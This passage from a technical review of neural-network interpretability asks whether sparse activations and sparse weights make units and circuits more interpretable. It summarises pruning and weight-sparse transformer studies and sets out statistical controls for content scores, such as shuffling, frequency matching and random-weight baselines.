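This limit could also affect the comparison between penalties. The average number of active latents stays about the same at a given k, but a penalty might make a few latents fire more often and most fire less often. The average purity across latents would then rise even if each latent matched a concept no better than before. Comparing latents with similar firing frequencies would rule this out.

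In these autoencoders, the ratio penalty increased population sparseness far more than the penalty on discarded activations did, and a classifier needed fewer latents per image to reach nearly full accuracy. But the penalty on discarded activations did more to make individual latents monosemantic. It produced larger gains in both MonoSemanticity and purity, even though it hardly changed the surviving activations.

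## Judging whether sparse weights make units clearer

Instead of limiting how many units are active, researchers can limit how many connections the units have, by setting most of a network's weights to zero. It is easy to run together three claims about such networks:

- Most of the weights are zero.
- The circuit for a task, meaning a set of units and connections that is enough to perform it, is small.
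- Each unit is monosemantic.

None of these guarantees the next. Suppose a unit has only two incoming connections, one from a dog detector and one from a tax-form detector. Its weights are very sparse, but it responds to two unrelated things. It could also belong to a tiny circuit for telling dogs from cats, and nobody studying that circuit would notice the response to tax forms, because the task includes no tax forms.

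### Interpretable units after pruning

The usual way to get sparse weights is pruning, which means training a network normally and then deleting its least important weights. Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, considered whether pruning makes units easier to interpret by removing clutter, makes them harder by forcing the network to compress its concepts, or makes no difference.

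They repeatedly removed 20 per cent of the remaining weights from ResNet-50, an image classifier. After each round they reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training and retrained the network, so it could learn new representations. They then used Network Dissection to count how many of 2,048 units in the later layers matched a labelled concept.

Pruning didn't make more units interpretable. The number of interpretable units stayed about the same for eight rounds, until 16.8 per cent of the weights were left, and then fell gradually along with accuracy.

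Although the total stayed steady, some individual units changed. After 89 per cent of the weights were removed, nearly 80 per cent of the originally interpretable units still matched a concept, and about 70 per cent of those matched the same one as before. So only about 56 per cent of the originally interpretable units kept their concept.

The survey *Toward Transparent AI* (2022) also distinguishes units from connections, concluding that sparse weights make it simpler to analyse how neurons are related but may not make individual neurons easier to interpret. *SPADE* (2023), however, reports that pruning improves interpretability. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) finds that moderate pruning can bring an image network's attention closer to human attention, but that too much pruning damages the concepts the network has learned.

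Pruned networks usually need further training, called fine-tuning, to regain accuracy, and fine-tuning alone can change the units. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, controlled for this by comparing three versions of the vision transformer DeiT-III: the original, one fine-tuned without pruning, and one fine-tuned in the same way after 70 per cent of its weights were pruned.

For each class of image, Zhang took the 50 neurons in the last block that most influenced the network's score for that class. A neuron's discriminability is the chance that a random image of the class activates it more than a random image of something else. For neurons that respond less to the class, it is the chance that the image of the class activates the neuron less. A score of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation. Zhang also applied this measure to the latents of sparse autoencoders trained on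 each version.

| Version of the network | Neurons | Autoencoder latents |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.853 | 0.687 |
| Fine-tuned without pruning | 0.773 | 0.673 |
| 70% pruned, then fine-tuned | 0.791 | 0.661 |

Fine-tuning alone lowered the neurons' score, and the pruned network scored slightly higher than this fine-tuned control. Comparing only the first and last rows would therefore wrongly suggest that pruning made the neurons less selective. In a second vision transformer, DeiT-B, pruning lowered the neurons' discriminability relative to the control, so its effect was not consistent across the two models.

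Pruning made the autoencoders' latents less selective in both networks. This is weak evidence about the networks themselves, because the lower scores may partly reflect worse autoencoders. In DeiT-III, between 68 and 86 per cent of the latents were dead, and the autoencoders reconstructed the pruned network's activations less accurately.

### Training with sparse weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept over the first half of training. By the end, about 1 in 1,000 weights was nonzero in the sparsest models.

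The layers of a transformer pass information through the residual stream, a list of values for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. Each position in the list is a channel. If each neuron can read from and write to only a few channels, spreading one concept over many channels should be harder.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations of a piece of code. In one task, it has to close a string with a single or double quotation mark to match the one that opened it. For each task, they searched for a small set of nodes that could still do the task with every other node fixed at its average activation over the training data. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

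Circuits in the sparse models had about 16 times fewer edges than circuits in dense models with the same loss on the training data. Disabling only the nodes in a circuit badly damaged performance on its task, so those nodes were necessary for the task.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string.

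The researchers also checked these nodes on the full training data and found that some, but not all, are monosemantic. Their example is a node that is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and close to zero elsewhere. It has a clear meaning even though it is active throughout every string. However, they picked this node because it was unusually clean, and they describe randomly chosen nodes as only "somewhat interpretable". In circuits for harder tasks, several nodes often represented the same concept while also serving other functions.

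The evidence for small circuits is much stronger than the evidence for monosemantic units. Gao and colleagues measured circuit size across many models and tasks, but for units they gave only examples, with no content score to compare sparse and dense models.

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, replicates the main results but presents evidence that the small circuits don't reflect how the models compute their answers. One possible cause, which Zhang also discusses, is that transformers rescale their activations before each layer. Removing most of the nodes makes the activations smaller, so the rescaling amplifies the remaining nodes, and a few nodes can then have the effect of many.

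### Two kinds of sparsity at once

Gao and colleagues limited activations as well as weights. At each set of nodes, the model kept only the quarter of activations furthest from zero. This is far less strict than keeping 8 of 8,192, as in *Sparse Transformer*, but it means the sparse weights may not be the only reason the units are clearer.

To separate the effects, the researchers varied one setting at a time.

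| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights | Smaller circuits, but higher loss |
| A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights | Smaller circuits and lower loss |
| Fewer nonzero activations | A better trade-off between circuit size and loss at first, then a worse one |

Weight sparsity makes circuits smaller even when the limit on activations stays the same. Gao and colleagues also conclude from this experiment that sparse weights let a model use more nonzero activations before its features become polysemantic. Their measurements of circuit size and loss don't establish this, because a polysemantic unit can belong to a small circuit, as in the example with dogs and tax forms.

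Making the weights sparser also raised the kurtosis of the residual stream, which the limit on activations doesn't directly control. The researchers used kurtosis to measure activation sparsity because residual channels are rarely exactly zero. They regard the rise as a good sign because, in their experience, sparser activations go with better features. But kurtosis doesn't measure what units respond to, and if it is computed across channels, a few with a wide range can raise it. The rise also makes it harder to isolate the effect of sparse weights, since activation sparsity changed too.

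Another of their tests favoured less sparse weights. A node is easier to explain if all that matters is whether it is on or off, so the researchers replaced each node's activation with one of two values and measured how well the circuit still worked. In models of the same total size, this generally harmed circuits less when more weights were nonzero, although the results were noisy. Some nodes need more than two values. For example, one node in the bracket-counting circuit has different values for text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list.

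### Interpreting single weights

If a network has few weights, it may be possible to explain them one at a time. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested this with an automated method in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*.

1. Set one weight to zero and find the places in a text where the model's predictions change most.
2. Show these places to a language model, which writes 100 short programs. Each is a guess about when the weight matters, such as "the current token is a digit".
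3. Restore the weight only where the program says it matters. The share of the lost performance that returns is called the recovery.
4. Restore the weight only in all the other places, and call the share that returns the inverse.
5. Score the program as the smaller of the recovery and 1 − inverse, and keep the best program.

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. Restoring it only on digits reduces the increase to 0.0001, so the recovery is 0.9. Restoring it everywhere except on digits leaves an increase of 0.0008, so the inverse is 0.2. The program that selects digits scores 0.8. The researchers call a weight interpretable if its best program scores at least 0.75 and selects no more than half of the text.

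They then tested each program on ten new sections of text, and counted a weight only if its average score was reliably high.

| Model | Training data | Weights | Interpretable share of nonzero weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Gao and colleagues | Python code | Sparse | 15.0% |
| From Drori | Simple stories | Sparse | 9.6% |
| From Drori | Simple stories | Dense | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | General text | Dense | 0.4% |

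The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which have the same architecture and training data. The share of nonzero weights that are interpretable is more than six times as high in the sparse model, but only about 2 per cent of that model's weights are nonzero. Out of every 100,000 weights, the sparse model would have about 190 that are nonzero and interpretable, and the dense model about 1,500. The sparse model's advantage is that it has far fewer uninterpretable weights, even though it also has fewer interpretable ones.

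Using a different language model to write the programs changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the four models stayed in the same order.

The score can also be high for descriptions that are too broad. If a weight matters only for the number 7, a program that selects every number gets a perfect score, because restoring the weight where it has no effect changes nothing. However, the short programs can't express many concepts, so the method may miss weights with a clear but more abstract role.

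Even if every weight into a neuron is interpretable, the neuron can still be polysemantic. It could, for example, have one clear weight for dogs and another for tax forms. In the cases that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined, the weights had more closely related roles. For example, a neuron that detects numbers has nine nonzero input weights, with separate descriptions such as one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

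Another neuron seems to detect verbs of speech, such as "said" and "whispered". Some of its weights increase its activation for these verbs, but others reduce it for verbs of thought, such as "believed", and several respond to commas and full stops. "Speech verbs" is a fair description of what activates the neuron most, but it leaves out much of what the neuron's weights do.

### Counting connections or nodes

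Zhang tested whether pruning also makes circuits smaller. Pruning made the weights of DeiT-III more modular, meaning easier to divide into groups with strong connections within them and weak ones between them. Zhang compared the network's modularity with that of copies whose weights were shuffled into random positions. The difference, called the modularity gap, rose from 0.27 to 0.54 at 70 per cent sparsity and to 1.03 at 90 per cent. Fine-tuning without pruning left it at 0.27.

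Most of the increase came from which connections pruning removed. When Zhang kept the remaining connections in place and shuffled only their weights, the gap at 70 per cent sparsity was 0.33.

The more modular networks didn't have simpler circuits. For each of 100 classes, Zhang looked for a small set of nodes that could reproduce the network's decisions about whether an image belonged to the class. To make the comparison fair, the circuits had to match their networks' decisions equally well.

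| Measure of circuit size | Original | 70% pruned, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all nodes | 15.0% | 15.8% |
| Share of the network's nonzero weights | 22.8% | 24.2% |

The pruned circuits contained about three times fewer weights, but this reflects only the pruning. Removing 70 per cent of the weights everywhere would leave any part of the network with about 3.3 times fewer. The circuits had slightly more nodes. In a separate comparison, fine-tuning alone added 0.24 percentage points and pruning added another 0.58.

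To check that these circuits contained what each class depends on, Zhang pruned the original network without fine-tuning it and then restored some of the deleted weights. Restoring weights in a class's own circuit undid 93 per cent of the damage to the network's predictions for that class, while restoring the same number elsewhere undid at most 42 per cent.

How researchers search for circuits can change the result. Zhang prevented the rescaling in each layer from amplifying the remaining nodes. Without this precaution, the pruned circuits looked smaller than the original ones, although the difference was within the margin of error. Zhang also trained circuits to match the network's decisions instead of the correct labels, because a search based on labels can find rules that the network doesn't use. In one test, such a search found nodes that identified images of an unrelated class as the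 target class with 93 per cent accuracy.

The difference between nodes and edges also matters for the 16-fold reduction that Gao and colleagues found, because they counted edges. Suppose a circuit has 100 nodes in one layer and 100 in the next. A dense network has 10,000 edges between them. If only 1 per cent of the weights are nonzero and they are spread at random, about 100 edges connect the same number of nodes. A lower edge count still helps someone trace the computation, but it doesn't show that fewer units are involved.

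Leo Gao's online note *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* explains that sparse weights imply sparse circuits if we treat neurons and residual channels as the features. But if a neuron mixes several features, a single connection can still represent many relations between features.

Conversely, a network with dense weights can have circuits with few units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary language model, makes verbs agree with their subjects. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference for the right verb form almost perfectly. Earlier work had often used the output of each block of neurons, which mixes the activations of many neurons. Using the neurons' own activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With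 a better method of estimating each neuron's influence, circuits of neurons were about as small as circuits of autoencoder latents.

These circuits have few nodes but many edges. Starting from the 1,000 most influential neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to reproduce more than 80 per cent of the model's preference.

A neuron's role in such a circuit is not enough to establish what it stands for in general, because it may have a broader or different meaning elsewhere. When the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found 257 influential neurons and selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. They sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Strengthening or weakening five of the groups changed the model's answer in the expected way. But one neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston,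 according to its automatic description, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un".

### Why the results differ

The studies used different networks, methods and measures.

| Study | Network | How the weights became sparse | Circuits | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankle and Bau | Image classifier | Pruning, then retraining from an early point | Not measured | Same number interpretable until accuracy fell |
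| Gao and colleagues | Small models of code | Sparse training | 16 times fewer edges | Some monosemantic |
| Zhang | Vision transformers | Pruning, then fine-tuning | Slightly more nodes | No consistent change in neurons beyond fine-tuning |
| Arora and colleagues | Large language model | Weights not sparse | About 200 neurons for one task | Clear descriptions for selected neurons |

Zhang suggests that the results differ mainly because of when the weights become sparse. A network that trains with few weights can organise its computation around them, whereas pruning deletes weights from a computation that has already formed. Two other studies that Zhang cites fit this explanation. In one, image networks trained to have modular weights had smaller circuits, so the difference isn't simply between language and vision. In the other, researchers rewrote the weights of a trained language model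 as products of sparse matrices and also found smaller circuits. Although they did this after training, the rewriting created new units, while pruning keeps the old ones.

Frankle and Bau's networks are an intermediate case, because the researchers retrained them almost from the beginning after each round of pruning. The pruned networks still had no more interpretable units than they had before pruning. That could be because the weights weren't sparse enough, or because smaller circuits and clearer units are separate effects.

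The studies differ a lot in how sparse their weights are. Each neuron in DeiT-III has 768 incoming weights, and pruning 70 per cent of them leaves about 230, which is plenty for mixing concepts, while the number detector described above has nine. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because at 90 per cent sparsity a DeiT-III neuron has about 77 incoming weights, slightly fewer than the speech-verb neuron's 86, and Zhang's circuits were still no smaller.

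The tasks also differ. Choosing between two quotation marks depends on one earlier token, whereas recognising an alligator among 1,000 classes may require many visual cues. Even in a perfectly organised network, recognising the alligator could need a larger circuit.

Zhang proposes training the same vision transformer from scratch with sparse weights, which would separate the effect of training from the effects of architecture and task. This would take a lot of computation, since Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of similar ability. To test whether the units become clearer, the experiment would also need a content score for a random sample of units in both networks, with the same limit on activations in each.

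## Running the measures together with controls

Lifetime sparseness and a content score can rise together even if sparse units are no more likely to represent a single concept. Rare firing may inflate the score, or both measures may depend on something else, such as the unit's layer. Separating these explanations requires measuring both on the same units, then repeating the measurements under conditions where a real link should disappear.

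### The procedure

1. **Fix the inputs, units and activity threshold before computing any scores.** Split the inputs into two sets, one for choosing each unit's preferred class or writing its description, and one for testing. Take a random sample of units, and report how many are dead.
2. **Report firing frequency, lifetime sparseness and population sparseness as distributions.** Check them for always-active units and for too few inputs, as described earlier.
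3. **Compute a content score on the test inputs.** For automated interpretation, also report false alarms at the unit's natural firing frequency.
4. **Test whether sparseness predicts the content score.** Calculate a rank correlation across units, separately for each layer and network, then run the controls below.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) uses a fixed threshold. It pools all positive activations in an autoencoder, takes their median, and counts a latent as active only above that value. It then plots the whole distribution of firing frequencies on a logarithmic scale.

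With this threshold, half of the positive activations count as firing, so a TopK autoencoder with m latents has a mean firing frequency of at most k/(2m). For k = 128, this limit is 0.39 per cent with 16,384 latents and 0.10 per cent with 65,536. Latents in wider autoencoders therefore fire less often on average, whatever they have learned.

The content score also needs a check for noise. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin tested the measures in SAEBench, a standard set of benchmarks for autoencoders, partly by rerunning them on the same autoencoder with different random seeds. Two measures failed several tests, and Chanin advises against using them. Noise in the content score weakens its correlation with sparseness. If two runs of the score correlate at 0.64 across units, a true correlation of 0.50 with sparseness will appear as about 0.50 × √0.64, or 0.40.

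### Shuffling the inputs

The simplest control is to randomly reassign the input labels on the columns of the response table. This leaves lifetime sparseness unchanged, but the content score should fall to chance.

The chance level depends on the measure. It is 0 for the correlation between activations and class labels, and 0.5 for a yes-or-no description test with equal numbers of firing and silent inputs. At chance, the MonoSemanticity score should average the mean similarity of all image pairs. With the encoders described earlier, that is about 0.07 for DINOv3 and 0.52 for CLIP, so a score of 0.5 is far above chance with DINOv3 but roughly at chance with CLIP.

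A score that stays high after shuffling doesn't measure content. The random unit in the CCMAS example fires on ten of a million images. After a shuffle, its ten firings will almost always fall in ten different classes again, so its CCMAS for the best class will still be 0.98. The researcher must choose the best class again after each shuffle. Keeping the original class would usually give a score of −1, because the unit would no longer fire on any image in it. That drop would make it seem that the original score had measured content.

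Testing many units against many concepts also produces chance matches. With 16,384 latents and 100 concepts, there are about 1.6 million pairs, and about 82,000 would pass a 5 per cent significance test by chance. *ConceptTracer* (2026), a tool for finding neurons associated with labelled concepts, corrects for this with a max-statistic method. Each shuffle contributes only its highest score over all pairs, and a real score must exceed nearly all of these maxima to pass.

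Shuffling is valid only if the shuffled items are interchangeable, and neighbouring tokens are not, because they tend to share a topic. Swapping the activations of whole passages is safer because it keeps runs of related tokens together.

A different shuffle reassigns responses among units rather than among inputs, to test whether the same units respond in the same way to every input. In *Complementary codes for odor identity and intensity in olfactory cortex*, Bolding and Franks (2017) recorded 459 neurons in awake mice exposed to six odours. If each odour's responses had fallen on random neurons, about 14 per cent of neurons would have fired more for some odours and less for others. Only 4 per cent did, so most responsive neurons were consistently either activated or suppressed. This shuffle preserves population sparseness for each odour but changes lifetime sparseness, so it can't replace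 shuffling the inputs.

*The Knowledge Microscope* (2025), which compares autoencoder latents with neurons, warns that sparse latents for different facts may look separate by chance. Its test keeps the number of facts at 2,591 and raises the share that involve a chosen relation from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 20 percentage points. Latents for that relation should become more active at each step, a pattern that a few chance activations are unlikely to produce.

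### Comparing units with equal firing frequency

If one autoencoder's latents have higher content scores than another's but also fire less often, rarity may explain the difference. One can test this by pairing each latent in the first autoencoder with one in the second that fires at nearly the same frequency, say within 10 per cent, and comparing the scores within pairs. If the gap disappears, the difference in frequency was enough to explain it. This control would help with the earlier comparisons between autoencoders with high and low L0.

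Frequency also affects which features autoencoders learn. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, some far more common than others. Four kinds of autoencoder each explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. The recovered features were almost always the most common ones. *Position* (2025) reports a related pattern in a small language model, where latents that fire more often are more likely to reappear when researchers retrain the autoencoder.

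Matching can fail if the matched units cover too narrow a range. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a model that predicts molecular structures, tested whether stable latents, those that reappear across training runs, are easier to interpret. It found no difference between stable and unstable latents matched by frequency, but both groups fell in a high-frequency band where almost no latent was clearly interpretable. The researchers then divided latents into three frequency bands and sampled 50 from each, concentrating on lower frequencies. Studies that match units should therefore report the frequencies of the matched pairs and how many units had no match.

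Matching is less useful for testing whether lifetime sparseness itself predicts meaning, because it removes most of the variation in sparseness. For a unit that is active on a fraction p of inputs and zero on the rest, the Treves-Rolls ratio is

a = p / (1 + CV²)

where CV is the coefficient of variation over the active inputs only. Among units that fire on 1 per cent of inputs, a is 0.01 if all the active responses are equal and 0.005 if they follow an exponential distribution. With many inputs, S is then between 0.990 and 0.995, which leaves little to correlate with anything. A better method is to shuffle each unit's inputs many times, subtract its average shuffled score from its real one, and correlate the difference with lifetime sparseness. This removes the part of the score that a unit gets merely for firing as often as it does.

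### Networks with random weights

Shuffling shows whether a score depends on the inputs, but not whether the network had to learn anything to get it. Measuring the score on a network with random connections can test that.

Pehlevan and Sompolinsky (2014), in *Selectivity and Sparseness in Randomly Connected Balanced Networks*, simulated a network of randomly connected excitatory and inhibitory neurons. They use "selectivity" to mean lifetime sparseness.

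| Neurons | Mean lifetime sparseness | Population sparseness |
|---|---|---|
| Excitatory | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Inhibitory | 0.56 | 0.62 |

Neurons in this network can respond differently to different stimuli even though each one adds up hundreds of inputs through random connections. The connections are strong and inhibition cancels most of the average excitation, so the small differences that remain between stimuli are large enough to determine whether a neuron fires.

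The network's lifetime sparseness depended on its input neurons, which already responded to some stimuli and not others, with a sparseness of 0.75. When Pehlevan and Sompolinsky made these input neurons respond equally to every stimulus, lifetime sparseness fell to 0, but population sparseness stayed high because some neurons happened to receive more connections than others. Giving every neuron the same number of connections brought population sparseness to 0 as well.

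The stimuli were random patterns of activity with no categories or shared content, so the neurons had no concept to represent, yet their lifetime sparseness was high. Neurons with similar preferences were also more likely to be connected, even though the network was built without regard to preferences. A few sensible-looking connections are therefore weak evidence that a network has learned a circuit.

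Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this control to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (originally titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*). They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the trained weights in each matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. One version kept the trained token embeddings, and another randomised those too. As a negative control, they gave the trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared, so that it received no consistent information about the text.

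They trained autoencoders on each version and scored 100 latents per autoencoder. A language model described each latent, then judged whether highlighted tokens in new examples activated it. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also measured how widely each latent's activity spread over different tokens, using an entropy that is 0 if only one token activates the latent.

The averages below cover the 16 latents per version for which the paper reports individual results, two from each of eight layers of the largest model.

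| Version of the model | Description score | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| Random weights and embeddings | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| Trained, with noise in place of tokens | 0.49 | 0.54 |

Sixteen latents are too few to show that the random models did better, but the graphs for the full samples also overlap, and only the noise version is near chance. The gap between trained and random models was wider in the smallest models. Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had already found in 2023 that description scores could distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one.

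Commenters in an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, mostly accepted the result but blamed the scoring method. One argued that autoencoders for random models find latents that fire on a single token, which are the easiest to describe. The description "fires on the word 'vegetables'" predicts such a latent almost perfectly. The same commenter gave a latent that tracks position in the text as an example of one a random model wouldn't produce. Another expected latents from random models to be of much lower quality, whatever their scores.

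The entropy figures support the argument about single tokens. A random model still gives the same token a similar activation each time, so an autoencoder can learn a latent for it. In the trained model, entropy rose in later layers, and some latents responded to many different tokens but matched their descriptions well. In the random models, latents with higher entropy tended to have lower description scores. Heap and colleagues conclude that average description scores can't show that a network has learned abstract concepts, but they don't claim that autoencoders fail to find such concepts.

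A latent for "vegetables" is monosemantic in a random network as well as in a trained one. The random-network control shows that the latent's score is not evidence of learning, but not that the score is wrong. To test the link between sparseness and the content score, one should run the whole procedure on both networks. If sparseness predicts the score equally well in the random network, training is not needed to explain the link. A fine-tuned but unpruned network complements this control by isolating the effect of pruning.

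Korznikov and colleagues left the language model unchanged and restricted the autoencoder instead. In one version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The latents had an average description score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a normal autoencoder. But this limit still leaves up to 36 per cent of a direction's squared length free to change, which is substantial in a space with 2,304 dimensions. When the researchers froze the encoder and let training adjust only each latent's threshold and decoder direction, only about 30 per cent of latents scored above 0.7. The small gap between 0.88 and 0.90 therefore doesn't show that purely random latents are as interpretable as learned ones.

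### Correlations caused by a third variable

Sparseness and interpretability may also correlate because both change with a third property, such as layer depth. A partial correlation estimates how strongly two quantities x and y are related after removing what a third quantity z predicts about each:

r(xy·z) = (r(xy) − r(xz) r(yz)) / √((1 − r(xz)²)(1 − r(yz)²))

In an invented example, sparseness and interpretability correlate at 0.50 across a network's units, and layer depth correlates at 0.70 with sparseness and 0.60 with interpretability. The partial correlation between sparseness and interpretability, controlling for depth, is (0.50 − 0.70 × 0.60) / √((1 − 0.70²) × (1 − 0.60²)), or about 0.14.

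Sparseness seemed to account for 25 per cent of the variation in interpretability before the adjustment for depth, but afterwards it accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation that depth leaves unexplained. With 100 independent units, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the partial correlation would run from about −0.06 to 0.33, so the relationship could be positive or negative. With 1,000 units, it would run from about 0.08 to 0.20. Redundant latents are not independent, so real intervals should be wider.

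The formula removes only straight-line relationships. If activity is sparse in the first and last layers but not in the middle, as in some of the BERT models described earlier, depth may strongly affect sparseness even though the correlation between them is near 0. Comparing units within each layer avoids this problem. Adjusting for something that sparseness itself changes is also a mistake, because it can remove part of a real effect.

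### Whether the network uses the unit

A high content score doesn't show that a unit affects the network's output. Liu and Deng (2026) object in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that the usual methods infer a latent's meaning from the inputs that activate it and overlook its role in the computation. They work out that role from the network's weights, then test it by removing the latent.

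A removal test needs its own control because removing a unit that fires often or strongly will usually change the output more, regardless of what the unit represents. The control should remove random units with similar firing frequencies and activation sizes. A small change doesn't prove that the network doesn't use the unit's concept, since other units may perform the same function.

Measuring effect and meaning together also shows whether the interpretable parts are the ones that matter. When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sorted individual weights by how much removing them changed the loss, about a quarter of the high-impact weights in their sparse models were interpretable. That share is higher than among all the nonzero weights, but most of the high-impact weights were still not interpretable.

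| Claim about a unit | Measurement | Control |
|---|---|---|
| "Rarely active" | Firing frequency and lifetime sparseness | More inputs and other thresholds |
| "One class" | Precision and recall on labelled test inputs | Shuffled labels, choosing the best class again each time |
| "One concept" | Content score on test inputs, and a check that the description names one concept | Shuffled inputs and units of equal firing frequency; a random-weight network if the claim is that the concept was learned |
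| "Used by the network" | Change in output after removing the unit | Removal of random units with similar frequency and activation size |
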